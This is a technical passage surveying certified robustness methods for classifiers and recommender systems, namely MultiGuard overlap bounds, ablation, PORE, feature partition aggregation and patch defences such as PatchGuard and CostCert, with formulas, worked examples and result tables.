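MultiGuard estimates the label probabilities with Clopper–Pearson intervals, as the top-k certificates do. When there are c classes and a false label receives n_j of n votes, the paper prints the upper bound on that label's probability as B(1 − α/c; n_j, n − n_j + 1). However, n_j and n − n_j + 1 are the shape parameters for a lower bound. The correct parameters are n_j + 1 and n − n_j, as in the earlier top-k certificate by Jia and colleagues.

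The printed formula gives the bound for one vote fewer than the label received, so the result is slightly too low, and it is undefined for a label with no votes. Many labels get no votes, so a program could not use the formula as printed without a special rule, and the error is probably only in the text. An implementation based on the paper still needs the corrected formula. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) repeats the misprint.

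### Watermarks and recommendations

Jiang and colleagues use the overlap guarantee to protect watermarks in AI-generated images. Their watermark is a string of 30 bits, and they treat each bit that equals 1 as a true label. If the watermark has m ones, the smoothed decoder returns k ones and at least q of them are correct, then at most m − q ones are missing and k − q are false. The number of wrong bits is therefore at most

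m + k − 2q.

The detector classifies an image as AI-generated if at least 83% of the bits match, which allows five errors. With m = k = 15, an overlap of q = 13 guarantees detection because it leaves at most four wrong bits. Applying the same theorem to the zeros gives a minimum number of wrong bits for the opposite attack, which forges a watermark in an ordinary image.

Jiang and colleagues got better results in their tests with another method, which calculates the share of matching bits for each noisy copy and takes the median of these shares instead of voting on individual bits. They attribute its advantage to correlations between bits. Their settings also put MultiGuard at a disadvantage, because they set both k and k′ to the number of ones in the watermark. Against removal attacks, neither group of labels can then have more than k′ members, so the joint terms never help.

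*PORE* (2023) gives recommender systems a similar guarantee against fake users who submit false ratings. It builds many recommenders from random subsets of the users and recommends items by taking a vote among them. *PORE* proves that at least a certain number of items from a given set, such as those a user is known to like, stay among the user's top recommendations. The attack changes the training data rather than the input.

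## Guaranteed label overlap under ablation

MultiGuard's overlap guarantee can be adapted from Gaussian noise to ablation, with a simpler proof. No published paper appears to state the result for changed pixels or words, so the derivation below does not come from a source. The closest published results are about protecting recommender systems against fake users.

As before, each vote contains k′ labels, the smoothed classifier returns k, and the input has m true labels. The aim is to find the largest overlap q that is guaranteed when the attacker changes up to r features.

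### How far a group of labels can move

An attack can change the votes from at most a share Δ of the ablated inputs, just as when each vote contains one label. Each label appears at most once per vote, so its probability still changes by at most Δ.

For a group of u labels, the sum of the label probabilities is the average number of group members that the base classifier names per ablated input. For any one ablated input, this number lies between zero and the smaller of k′ and u. An attack can therefore change the sum by at most

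min(k′, u) · Δ.

Five labels together can lose no more than a single label can if k′ = 1, but they can lose three times as much if k′ = 3.

### The test for q

The comparison between true and false labels is the same as in MultiGuard. Let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … again be the probabilities of the m − q + 1 least probable true labels before the attack, and b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … those of the k − q + 1 most probable false labels. The certificate must guarantee that, after the attack, the most probable label in the first group is still more probable than the least probable label in the second.

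After the attack, the strongest of the first u true labels has at least the average of their probabilities, and the weakest of the first v false labels has at most the average of theirs. At least q true labels therefore stay if

max over u of (a₁ + … + a_u − min(k′, u)Δ) / u
\> min over v of (b₁ + … + b_v + min(k′, v)Δ) / v,

where u runs from 1 to m − q + 1 and v from 1 to k − q + 1. With one true label and k′ = 1, the left side is p_l − Δ and the right side is the joint limit for k rivals, which is the top-k theorem of Jia and colleagues.

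For k′ = 1, no test based on the same label probabilities can do better, apart from ties and rounding to whole ablated inputs, because whenever this test fails, the attack succeeds against some base classifier with those probabilities. The attack switches all of that classifier's votes on the affected ablated inputs from the weakest true labels to the strongest false ones.

The test can be improved for larger k′. Suppose k′ = 2 and the base classifier outputs "lighthouse" as one of its two labels for every ablated version of a photograph. That label takes up one of the two places in every vote, so the other true labels can lose at most Δ votes between them, whereas the test uses a bound of 2Δ.

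### A worked example

A photograph has 1,024 pixels, and each ablated version shows 50 of them. The base classifier names one label per version, and the smoothed classifier returns two. The label probabilities are:

- true labels: lighthouse 0.40, sea 0.38
- false labels: boat 0.12, castle 0.06, all others together 0.04

If the attacker changes five pixels, Δ is about 0.222, and neither true label can be certified on its own. The lighthouse keeps at least 0.178 and the sea at least 0.158. When the top-k theorem is applied to the lighthouse alone, the sea counts as one of its two strongest rivals, so the attacker only has to raise the boat, which can reach 0.342. Even if only false labels counted as rivals, the boat and the castle could both reach (0.12 + 0.06 + 0.222)/2, or 0.201, which is above both lower bounds.

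Bounding the two true labels jointly gives a stronger guarantee. Their total falls from 0.78 to no less than 0.558, so the larger of the two is at least 0.279. This is above 0.201, so at least one true label stays in the returned set, although the proof does not show which one.

For q = 1, the methods give these limits:

| Method | Δ must stay below | Largest number of changed pixels |
|---|---|---|
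| Each true label alone, with the other one as a rival | 0.140 | 3 |
| Each true label alone, with only false labels as rivals | 0.207 | 4 |
| True labels together, false labels together | 0.300 | 7 |

For q = 2, joint bounds don't improve the certified radius. The attacker only has to replace the label "sea" with "boat", and every method gives a radius of two pixels. When a safety requirement is that all true labels stay in the top k, Zhou and colleagues suggest certifying them one at a time, which is simpler and gives just as large a radius.

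The certificate at five pixels also needs enough votes. With 20 classes, an error rate of 0.001 and 100,000 votes in these proportions, the comparison becomes about 0.273 against 0.204, and the guarantee still holds. With 1,000 votes, the number MultiGuard used, the intervals are too wide for the guarantee to hold.

### More labels per vote

The choice of k′ involves the same trade-off as in MultiGuard. Another invented photograph, with three true labels and k = 3, shows its size under ablation:

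| Label | Probability with k′ = 1 | Probability with k′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse (true) | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Sea (true) | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Rock (true) | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Boat (false) | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Castle (false) | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Pier (false) | 0.00 | 0.10 |

With k′ = 1, the lighthouse takes nearly all the votes, and the boat narrowly beats the rock to third place. The classifier returns two of the three true labels. With k′ = 3, it returns all three. If the image again has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them visible, the certified radii are:

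| True labels guaranteed (q) | k′ = 1 | k′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 pixels | 11 pixels |
| 2 | 0 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 3 | no guarantee, even without an attack | 5 pixels |

Raising k′ from 1 to 3 shrinks the guarantee for a single label by about half. To remove all three true labels, the attacker must raise the boat, the castle and the pier above the lighthouse. With k′ = 1, these three false labels start with 0.04 in total and have to share Δ. With k′ = 3, they start with 0.47, and each can gain the full Δ because each altered vote can include all three.

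This also limits a perfect base classifier. If k′ = k, each false label can gain Δ without taking anything from the others, so no overlap is provable once Δ reaches one half. In this example, the limit is 13 pixels for k′ = 3 and 27 for k′ = 1.

The best k′ depends on the number of true labels. Raising k′ improves the guarantees for q = 2 and q = 3 if the extra labels in each vote are true, as they mostly are here. On an image with one true label, at least two of the three labels in every vote are false when k′ = 3.

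### Fake users in recommender systems

For each vote, *PORE* draws s of the d genuine users at random, trains a recommender on their ratings alone, and uses it to recommend k′ items to each of them. Every user then gets the k items with the most votes. The attacker may add up to r fake users with any ratings.

Adding users differs from changing features because it does not destroy any clean votes. Every sample of genuine users is still possible after the attack, but each becomes less likely because the pool is larger. The probability of each such sample shrinks by the factor

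w = C(d, s) / C(d + r, s).

An item with probability p therefore keeps at least w · p. The attacker cannot make one true item lose more than this by sparing another, so a joint bound on the true items has no advantage: it would only give the average of their reduced probabilities, which is never higher than the largest one. With ablation, however, an attacker may be able to concentrate the loss on one label, and the joint bound limits how many labels can lose that much at once.

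False items shrink by the same factor but can gain votes from samples that include a fake user. Each recommender serves only the users in its own sample, so for a given user the only samples that matter are those that include this user. Dividing both sides of the comparison by w gives *PORE*'s theorem, apart from rounding. At least q items from a chosen set stay among the k recommendations if

a₁ > min over v of (b₁ + … + b_v + min(k′, v)σ) / v, with σ = s / (w(d + r)) − s/d.

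Here a₁ is the q-th highest probability in the chosen set, and v again runs from 1 to k − q + 1. The set can consist of items the user is known to like or the items recommended before the attack.

MovieLens-100k contains about 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films. With s = 200, a single fake user appears in 21% of the samples, and at least one of three fake users appears in 51%. For one fake user, σ is about 0.057. No item's probability for a given user can exceed 200/943, or 0.212, because only that fraction of the samples includes the user. A certificate that compares a true item only with the strongest false one would require a lead of 0.057, or 27% of the votes cast for that user. To push every true item off a list of ten, however, the attacker has to raise ten false items, and with k′ = 1 those items share the 0.057.

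In *PORE*'s experiments, bounding false items jointly gives stronger guarantees than applying an earlier certificate, designed for classifiers trained on random subsets of the data, to each item separately. On MovieLens-10M, which has about ten million ratings, the earlier certificate guarantees nothing once there is one fake user, while *PORE* still gives nonzero guarantees.

The theorem applies only when the starting ratings contain no fake users. It covers adding fake users but not removing them, so, unlike a certificate for changed pixels, a certificate computed on contaminated data does not cover the clean original.

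### What the recommender guarantee costs

Without fake users, *PORE* recommends about as well as an ordinary system. The table gives the percentage of the ten recommended films that were among the quarter of each user's ratings held back for testing. The samples contained 300 users for MovieLens-100k and 1,000 of the 6,040 users for MovieLens-1M.

| Data and base algorithm | One recommender trained on all users | *PORE* |
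|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, item similarity | 33.1 | 33.3 |
| MovieLens-100k, Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 35.0 | 35.2 |
| MovieLens-1M, item similarity | 27.0 | 26.3 |
| MovieLens-1M, Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 32.4 | 36.3 |

Ablating images reduces accuracy much more than sampling users does, probably in part because it keeps a much smaller share of the data. A sample of 300 users is 32% of MovieLens-100k, while an ablated ImageNet picture typically keeps 2% of its pixels.

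The main drawback is computation, because *PORE* has to train a new recommender for every vote, whereas an image classifier can be trained once and then vote on any number of ablated images. *PORE* trained 100,000 recommenders by default and 1,000 for MovieLens-10M, but the same set serves all users. It also divides its error rate of 0.001 among all users and items, so with 99.9% confidence every user's guarantee is correct at the same time.

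The choice of k′ affects robustness much as it does for images. With more items per vote, *PORE* guarantees more when there is one fake user, but the guarantees disappear sooner as fake users are added. The theorem implies that, with s = 200 and k = 10 on MovieLens-100k, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee any item against more than 10 fake users if k′ = 1, or more than two if k′ = 10. Unlike MultiGuard, *PORE* found little difference between values of k′ when there was no attack. Votes from different samples of users may already be varied enough to give several good items a share of the votes.

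### Limiting how much a fake user can rate

*PORE* allows each fake user to rate every film. On MovieLens-100k, that would be 1,682 ratings, compared with an average of 106 for a genuine user, so such accounts would be easy to detect. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, assume instead that each fake user rates at most t items. Their method deletes all of a user's ratings with probability h₁ and each remaining rating with probability h₂. The chance that r fake users leave no trace is then at least

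(h₁ + (1 − h₁)h₂ᵗ)ʳ.

This replaces w in the overlap test. The limit on ratings helps only if h₂ is high or t is small. For example, with h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.8, a fake user with ten ratings disappears with probability 0.911, compared with 0.900 without the limit.

The proof by Lai and colleagues supports a slightly stronger theorem than the one they state. In the proof, the attack dilutes the original votes for both the true and the false items, but the stated condition omits this factor for the false items. The condition is still valid, but it can certify fewer items than the proof allows.

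Lai and colleagues compared the two methods on MovieLens-100k with ten recommendations per user and at most ten ratings per fake user. The results, in per cent, are:

| Fake users | Certified precision, *PORE* | Certified precision, Lai and colleagues | Certified recall, *PORE* | Certified recall, Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3 | 20.9 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
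| 5 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The values for zero fake users are ordinary precision and recall. They are lower than in *PORE*'s own tests, probably in part because Lai and colleagues held back only 15% of the ratings, which leaves fewer films that count as correct.

On a list of ten, a precision of 8.1% means the method guarantees an average of 0.81 correct films per user, down from about two without an attack. Three fake users are enough to cause this drop, though they increase the number of users by only 0.3%. *PORE* guarantees 0.56 films in the same test, but its guarantee also covers fake users who rate more than ten films. With ten fake users, both methods guarantee fewer than 0.2 films per user.

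Overlap guarantees can also apply to explanations of a classifier's output. *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) studies programs that mark the most important connections in a network, such as the bonds in a molecule. It divides the network into parts, combines the results by voting, and proves how many connections an attacker can change while at least a given number of the marked ones stay marked. The division is fixed, so the guarantee holds with certainty and needs no sampling.

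## Feature partitions in place of random samples

Ablation estimates the label probabilities from a random sample of votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Feature Partition Aggregation*, avoid sampling by fixing the visible features of each vote in advance. They divide the d features into T non-overlapping groups and train a separate *submodel* on each group. Each submodel casts one vote, and the classifier ranks the labels by number of votes. In 2024 they published a revised version, *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, with an additional voting rule.

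With 25 groups, for example, each submodel receives about 41 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A submodel's hidden pixels are always in the same positions, so Hammoudeh and Lowd need no special symbol to mark them and set them to zero.

The idea comes from Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), which divides the training examples, rather than the features, among the submodels. This division protects against inserted or deleted training examples (more than 500 for at least half of the MNIST test images), but changing a single feature of the test input can still alter every submodel's vote.

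### Half the gap in votes

Each feature belongs to one group, so changing it can alter at most one vote. In the worst case, every altered vote moves from the leading label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Suppose the leading label has n_A votes, the runner-up has n_B, and ties count against the leading label. It stays on top as long as n_A − r > n_B + r, so the certified radius is

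r = ⌊(n_A − n_B − 1) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is the gap condition for ablation with r/T in place of Δ. Hammoudeh and Lowd break ties by a fixed order of the labels, so they subtract the 1 only for rivals that come earlier in that order.

Suppose 25 submodels cast 12 votes for the true label and 6, 4 and 3 for the other labels. The radius is ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. If two votes switch from the true label to the runner-up, the true label still leads 10 to 8, but a third switch produces a tie at 9.

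This guarantee holds with certainty because the program counts all 25 possible votes. In ablation, the votes are only a random sample, which may be misleading. If the 25 votes were such a sample, 12 votes for the true label would show only that its probability is at least 0.19, with 99.9% confidence, which is far too low to certify anything.

### The radius for a top-k list

For longer lists, Hammoudeh and Lowd compute the radius by simulating the worst attack one vote at a time. At each step, the program takes a vote from the protected label and gives it to whichever label is currently in place k+1. It stops when the protected label drops out of the top k, and the radius is one less than the number of votes moved. (If the protected label runs out of votes while still on the list, the program takes votes from the leading label instead.)

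With the same 25 votes and k = 2, the simulation runs as follows:

| Altered votes | True label | First rival | Second rival | Third rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

After five altered votes, the first rival is ahead of the true label and the second is tied with it. Ties count against the true label, so the list no longer includes it and the top-2 radius is 4. For k = 3, the same procedure gives a radius of 5.

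The simulation gives out the attacker's votes one at a time, each to the rival that has the fewest. Jia and colleagues' condition for ablation gives the same radii if we replace Δ with r/T. For partitions, the result is exactly tight for every k because votes are whole numbers from the start. No proof based on the vote counts alone can certify a larger radius, since each submodel might change its answer as soon as any feature in its group changes.

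The same substitution works in the overlap test for several true labels, because that test depends only on the share of votes an attack can alter. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that their simulation also applies to other voting defences, including *Deep Partition Aggregation*, whose original certificate covers only the top label.

### The run-off vote

The revised version adds a run-off voting rule with two rounds. The first round is the ordinary vote, and the two labels with the most votes advance. In the second round, every submodel votes for whichever of these two it scores higher, so submodels that first voted for an eliminated label also help decide the winner.

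An attacker can defeat the winner in two ways:

- A rival reaches the second round and wins it. Altering one submodel can change its vote in both rounds, so the number of changes needed is at least the larger of the numbers needed for each round.
- Two rivals overtake the winner in the first round. The radius against this attack is the top-2 radius of the ordinary vote.

The certified radius is the smaller of the radii for the two attacks. In the example, seven submodels voted for the second or third rival. If five of them prefer the true label to the first rival, the true label wins the second round by 17 to 8, which gives a radius of ⌊8/2⌋ = 4. The top-2 radius is also 4, so if no other rival would do better in the second round, the run-off certifies four changed features, compared with two for the ordinary vote.

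The run-off improved certified accuracy at almost every radius and number of submodels that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, by up to 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.3 on MNIST. It doesn't help with top-k lists, because the second round picks a single winner without ranking the other labels, and the top-k certificate uses only the ordinary vote.

### Changes to the training data

Unlike ablation, partitioning also protects against an attacker who tampers with the training data. If an attacker changes a feature in the training examples, only the submodel trained on that feature's group can change. The guarantee therefore holds as long as the total number of features changed in the training data, the test input or both is no larger than the radius. A feature changed in both places counts once.

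The attacker may change any number of training examples. With r = 25 on CIFAR-10, the attacker may rewrite the same 25 pixel positions in all 50,000 training images, or 1.25 million pixels in total. With 115 submodels and the ordinary vote, the guarantee at this radius holds for 34.7% of the test images. Training must be reproducible, for example with a fixed random seed, so that retraining a submodel on unchanged data produces the same submodel.

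Such attacks are plausible when different organisations supply different columns of a table, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note for healthcare data. One compromised supplier could then alter its columns in every row. One way to choose the groups, based on the proof, is to put all columns from one supplier in the same group. A compromised supplier can then alter only one vote, however many columns it controls.

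The basic guarantee assumes that the training labels are correct. Every submodel learns from all the labels, so a single wrong one could in principle alter every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd address this by also dividing the training examples among the submodels, so that each label influences only one of them. The same radius then covers changed features and changed labels together, but each submodel has fewer training examples. A variant divides the labels but lets every submodel keep all the examples.

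### Median radii compared with ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with Jia and colleagues' version of ablation on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. The Weather dataset has 128 features for predicting a temperature to within 3 °C, and the Ames dataset has 352 for predicting a house price to within 15%. For these numerical predictions, the classifier returns the median of the submodels' answers. With 21 submodels, the median stays below an upper limit if at least 11 answers do, so each answer counts as a vote on whether the limit holds. The lower limit works the same way.

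The table shows each method's largest median radius and its accuracy at that setting without an attack. Where several ablation settings share the same median, it reports the most accurate one.

| Data | Ablation: median radius | Ablation: accuracy | Partition: median radius | Partition: accuracy | Submodels (T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 115 |
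| MNIST | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 12 pixels | 87.2% | 60 |
| Weather | 1 feature | 75.2% | 4 features | 76.1% | 21 |
| Ames | 1 feature | 67.2% | 3 features | 65.5% | 21 |

On MNIST, the two extra pixels reduce accuracy by six percentage points. Partitioning compares more favourably at the same radius. At a median radius of 10 pixels, it reaches 96.1% accuracy on MNIST with 25 submodels and 75.0% on CIFAR-10 with 40, while ablation reaches 93.1% and 64.7%.

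The image results in the table use the run-off. With the ordinary vote, the best medians are 11 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST, so ablation does better on MNIST.

On the tabular datasets, part of partitioning's advantage comes from using a better type of model. Its submodels are ensembles of decision trees, which suit tabular data but are hard to train on randomly ablated inputs, so ablation used a linear model. When partitioning also uses linear submodels, its best medians fall to 3 features on Weather and 2 on Ames, still more than ablation's 1.

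When each vote uses the same number of features, the formula for altered votes gives a slightly lower share for ablation than for partitioning. With 25 groups, an attacker who changes eight pixels can alter 8/25, or 32%, of the votes by choosing each pixel from a different group. With 41 randomly chosen pixels per vote, Δ is 28%, because some samples contain two or more of the changed pixels.

Partitioning makes up for this with more accurate votes. Each submodel always receives the same pixels and can specialise in them, whereas ablation's base classifier must handle any selection. The pixels can also be evenly spaced, which gives each submodel a coarse view of the whole picture. With 25 submodels, even spacing raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 percentage points compared with random groups. But some of the gain over ablation on CIFAR-10 may come from the network, because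 Hammoudeh and Lowd's architecture reaches 95.4% accuracy on complete images, while the ResNet-18 that Levine and Feizi used reaches 93.0%.

### Results for top-3 lists

The 2023 version of the paper also contains results for longer lists. These are the certified top-3 accuracies in per cent:

| Data and settings | Changed pixels | Ablation | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, s = 25, T = 115 | 1 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
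| | 10 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| | 30 | 38.7 | 50.9 |
| | 50 | 13.6 | 31.4 |
| MNIST, s = 45, T = 25 | 5 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| | 10 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| | 15 | 60.8 | 54.7 |

Partitioning does much better than ablation on CIFAR-10, but the comparison at large radii puts ablation at a disadvantage because it uses s = 25 visible pixels. At that setting, no top-3 vote can certify many more than 50 changed pixels, and a smaller s would raise this limit. Later results for a single label show that s has a large effect. With 26 changed pixels, ablation certifies 12.3% of CIFAR-10 images at s = 25 but 35.8% at s = 7. The best partition certifies 35.6% with the ordinary vote and 38.4% with the run-off.

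When both methods use their best settings, partitioning with the ordinary vote has little or no advantage on CIFAR-10, and the top-3 gap would probably shrink too. The run-off is not available for lists, so the stronger reasons to use partitions for them are certainty, protection of the training data and speed.

Hammoudeh and Lowd report in the published version that certification with feature partitions is 235 to 3,134 times faster than with ablation. In the 2023 timings, ablation took 4.7 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, while 115 submodels took about 7 milliseconds.

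### Choosing the number of submodels

The number of submodels T plays the role that s plays in ablation. If all submodels agree on a label, it stays in the top k for any r below kT/(k+1), so more submodels raise the ceiling. But each one then sees fewer features. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10, with accuracies and medians for the run-off:

| Submodels (T) | Pixels per submodel | Ceiling for k = 1 | Ceiling for k = 3 | Accuracy without attack | Median radius |
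|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 2 | 3 | 91.8% | 2 |
| 25 | 41 | 12 | 18 | 78.6% | 8 |
| 40 | 26 | 19 | 29 | 75.0% | 10 |
| 115 | 9 | 57 | 86 | 62.4% | 13 |
| 250 | 4 | 124 | 187 | 53.5% | 5 |

In the 2023 version, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest setting the number of submodels, T, to about (k+1)/k times the desired radius. This is too low for CIFAR-10. For a radius of 13 and k = 1, the rule gives 26 submodels, and even a unanimous vote among them certifies robustness to only 12 changed pixels when ties count against the label. Of the values they tested, T = 115 did best.

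Some values of T work poorly for images. If T is 32 and every 32nd pixel goes to the same submodel, each submodel sees only one column of a CIFAR-10 image, because the image is 32 pixels wide. Hammoudeh and Lowd left such values out of their tables. They also tried giving each submodel a compact block of pixels. This worked much worse than random groups because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and many blocks miss the centre of the image.

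### Separated features and training time

A submodel cannot learn a pattern that depends on features in different groups. Suppose the best sign of fraud in a table of orders is that the billing country and the delivery country differ. If the two columns are in different groups, no submodel can compare them, and voting cannot recover that information. With random ablation, at least some votes are made with both columns visible.

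Overlapping groups would keep more features together, but computing the exact radius is then intractable in general. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a restricted form of overlap that remains easy to certify. On Weather with T = 31, it raised or lowered certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. Overlap therefore recovers little of the accuracy lost through partitioning. A single model with all the features is right on 92.7% of Weather predictions, compared with 76.1% for 21 submodels.

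Training is the most time-consuming step for images. The 115 submodels for CIFAR-10 took 17.4 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 1.7 hours for ablation's single base classifier. Each submodel is a full network and takes about nine minutes to train, however few pixels it receives. The submodels are independent, so an operator with enough machines can train them all at once. Ablation is slower on tabular data. Its model for Weather took almost an hour and a half to train, while the 31 tree-based submodels took less than five minutes in total.

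Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test their method on the full ImageNet collection. They note that certified defences against tampered training data generally avoid it because training on it takes so much computation. There are therefore no feature-partition results to compare with Jia and colleagues' top-3 results for ImageNet.

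## Top-k guarantees against image patches

Compact groups of visible pixels are the better choice against a patch attack, although Hammoudeh and Lowd found that they work badly against scattered changes. The pixels of a patch are adjacent, so if the visible pixels of each vote are adjacent too, the patch appears in fewer votes. It takes up more of each vote it appears in, but this doesn't help the attacker, because a single changed pixel may already be enough to alter a vote.

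Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, replaced the scattered visible pixels of their earlier method with one square block or one vertical strip, so that fewer votes would include part of a patch. In their example, a 3 by 3 patch lies somewhere in an 8 by 8 image. If each vote shows four scattered pixels, 46.3% of the votes include part of the patch. If the four pixels form a 2 by 2 block, only 25% do.

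### Strips and blocks

A strip can start at any column and continues at the opposite edge if it runs out of room, so an image has as many strips as columns. A patch touches a strip if they share at least one column. The number of strips that a patch touches is therefore

N = patch width + strip width − 1.

For square blocks, the same count applies in both directions, so N = (patch side + block side − 1)².

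An ImageNet picture 224 pixels wide has 224 strips. If each strip is 19 pixels wide, a 32 by 32 patch touches 50 of them, or 22%. If each vote were instead based on 1,000 scattered pixels, about a quarter as many as a strip shows, only about one vote in a billion would avoid the same patch.

The height of a patch does not affect how many strips it touches, so a guarantee for a 32 by 32 patch also holds if the attacker rewrites 32 adjacent columns from top to bottom, which is one seventh of the picture. But strips offer little protection against scattered changes, because twelve changed pixels spaced 19 columns apart touch every strip.

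With so few possible votes, a program can count them all, so the guarantee is certain, as with feature partitions. For 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi also certified more images by counting all 32 strips (57.4%) than by sampling strips at random (50.4%). Strips did better than blocks on both MNIST (53.2% against 44.0%) and, by a small margin, CIFAR-10.

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) improved the votes by changing the base classifier to a *vision transformer*, which divides an image into small squares and can relate any square to any other in every layer. The method removes completely hidden squares, which saves computation and lets the network relate the visible ones directly. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, combines neighbouring pixels step by step and has to process the hidden areas too.

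With 19-pixel strips on ImageNet, a large ResNet correctly classified 61.4% of unattacked images and had a certified accuracy of 28.1% against 32 by 32 patches. A vision transformer of similar size raised these accuracies to 69.3% and 38.3%, and the time for 1,024 images fell from 695 seconds to 32.

### One rival at a time

To certify a single label, Levine and Feizi and Salman and colleagues use the gap condition, which requires a lead of more than 2N votes. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, show that this is stricter than necessary, because a patch can only touch adjacent votes. Their example is a row of eleven votes, each either correct (C) or wrong (W):

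C C W C C W C C W C C

A patch can change any three adjacent votes. The correct label leads 8 to 3, which fails the gap condition because that requires a lead of more than six. But any three adjacent votes include at least one wrong vote, so the attacker can change at most two correct votes, and the correct label still wins 6 to 5. A program can verify this by checking each patch position separately.

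Two defences from 2020 use such position checks for top-k lists. Clipped BagNet (CBN), by Zhang and colleagues, builds on a network that scores many small image regions separately and adds up the scores. A patch could produce one score that outweighs all the others, so CBN squeezes every score into the range from −1 to 1. If a patch touches N regions, a rival label can outscore the true label by at most 2N in those regions. The true label therefore stays ahead of any rival that it beats by more than 2N in the untouched regions.

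PatchGuard, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, can use either small regions or strips. For each label, it finds the highest-scoring group of adjacent regions as large as the area a patch can affect. It discards that group and ranks the labels by their remaining scores. If the attacker gives a rival label a very high score inside the patch, PatchGuard discards the patch for that label. If the attacker gives it a lower score, PatchGuard discards another group that scores at least as high. Either way, the rival ends with no more than its original score outside the patch. The certificate allows for the true label losing both the patch and its best remaining group.

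The top-k test is the same for both defences. At each patch position, the program counts the other labels that could tie with or outrank the true label. If this count is below k at every position, the true label stays in the top k.

This test checks each rival label separately, as if the attacker supported no other. That is reasonable when each region gives every label its own score, as in CBN, because one manipulated region could then give many rivals high scores at once. But the test is too pessimistic when each strip casts a single vote, because it counts all N of the attacker's votes for each of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels, although each vote can go to only one label.

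### CostCert's joint count

Zhou and colleagues' method, CostCert, makes the rivals share the N votes. It starts from the *clean votes*, which come from strips that the patch does not touch. The attacker can't change these votes but has full control over the others. For each patch position, CostCert takes the following steps:

1. Discard the votes from all touched strips and count the clean votes of each label.
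2. Count the rivals that already have at least as many clean votes as the true label l. If there are k or more, the certificate fails.
3. Otherwise, add the strongest remaining rivals until there are k in total, and work out how many extra votes the added rivals need to tie with l. This total is the *smallest tie cost*.
4. If the tie cost is N or less, the certificate fails.

If no position fails, l stays in the top k for every patch of that size.

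Write clean(l) for the clean votes of l. If j rivals are already level with l or ahead of it, the attacker needs k − j more, and

tie cost = (k − j) × clean(l) − (the clean votes of the k − j strongest rivals below l).

As in the top-k theorem for ablation, the rival labels with the most votes need the fewest extra votes to overtake l. The attacker has no reason to give any votes to l. CostCert counts ties against l, so the result doesn't depend on how the classifier breaks them.

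Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a panda that receives nine votes for "panda", four for "dog" and four for "cat". A patch can touch three strips, and at the worst position all three had voted for "panda". That leaves six clean votes for "panda" and four each for "dog" and "cat".

If the program compares one rival label at a time, "dog" can reach 4 + 3 = 7, and so can "cat". Both exceed 6, so "panda" could apparently fall to third place. A top-3 guarantee is useless here because there are only three labels.

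CostCert finds that each rival needs two votes to tie with "panda". For k = 2, the tie cost is

2 × 6 − (4 + 4) = 4,

and the attacker has only three votes, so "panda" stays in the top two. For k = 1, the tie cost is 6 − 4 = 2, which the attacker can afford. The separate comparisons give the attacker six votes, three for each rival.

CostCert also avoids checking every possible distribution of the attacker's votes. It only has to sort the labels by their clean votes at each position. For a 32 by 32 patch on ImageNet, there are about 10⁸⁶ ways to distribute 50 votes among 999 wrong labels. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took about 17 minutes once the votes were available.

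### Clean votes and the top-k ablation theorem

In Jia and colleagues' top-k theorem for ablation, the rivals also share one budget. Applied to the panda example, with three altered votes out of 17 in place of Δ, the theorem gives the same result. "Panda" keeps at least 9 − 3 = 6 votes, and the dog and the cat cannot both exceed (4 + 4 + 3)/2 = 5.5.

The two methods agree here because the patch touches only votes for "panda". The theorem always assumes this worst case, in which the true label loses N votes while its rivals keep all of theirs and gain N more. CostCert instead removes each touched vote from the label that had it and adds it to the attacker's budget. If a touched strip had voted for a rival, the true label loses nothing, and the rival can regain the vote only from the shared budget.

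In Xiang and colleagues' row of eleven votes, the correct label wins the clean vote 6 to 5. The theorem guarantees the correct label only five votes and limits the wrong one to six, so it certifies nothing.

CostCert certifies every image that the theorem would certify for the same strips, and sometimes more. Apart from the treatment of ties, no proof that uses only the recorded votes could certify more images, because if the tie cost is N or less at some position, the touched strips could vote so that k rivals tie with the true label.

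CostCert can check every patch position because a 32-pixel patch has only 193 possible horizontal positions in an ImageNet image. Scattered pixel changes can be arranged in far too many ways to check them all.

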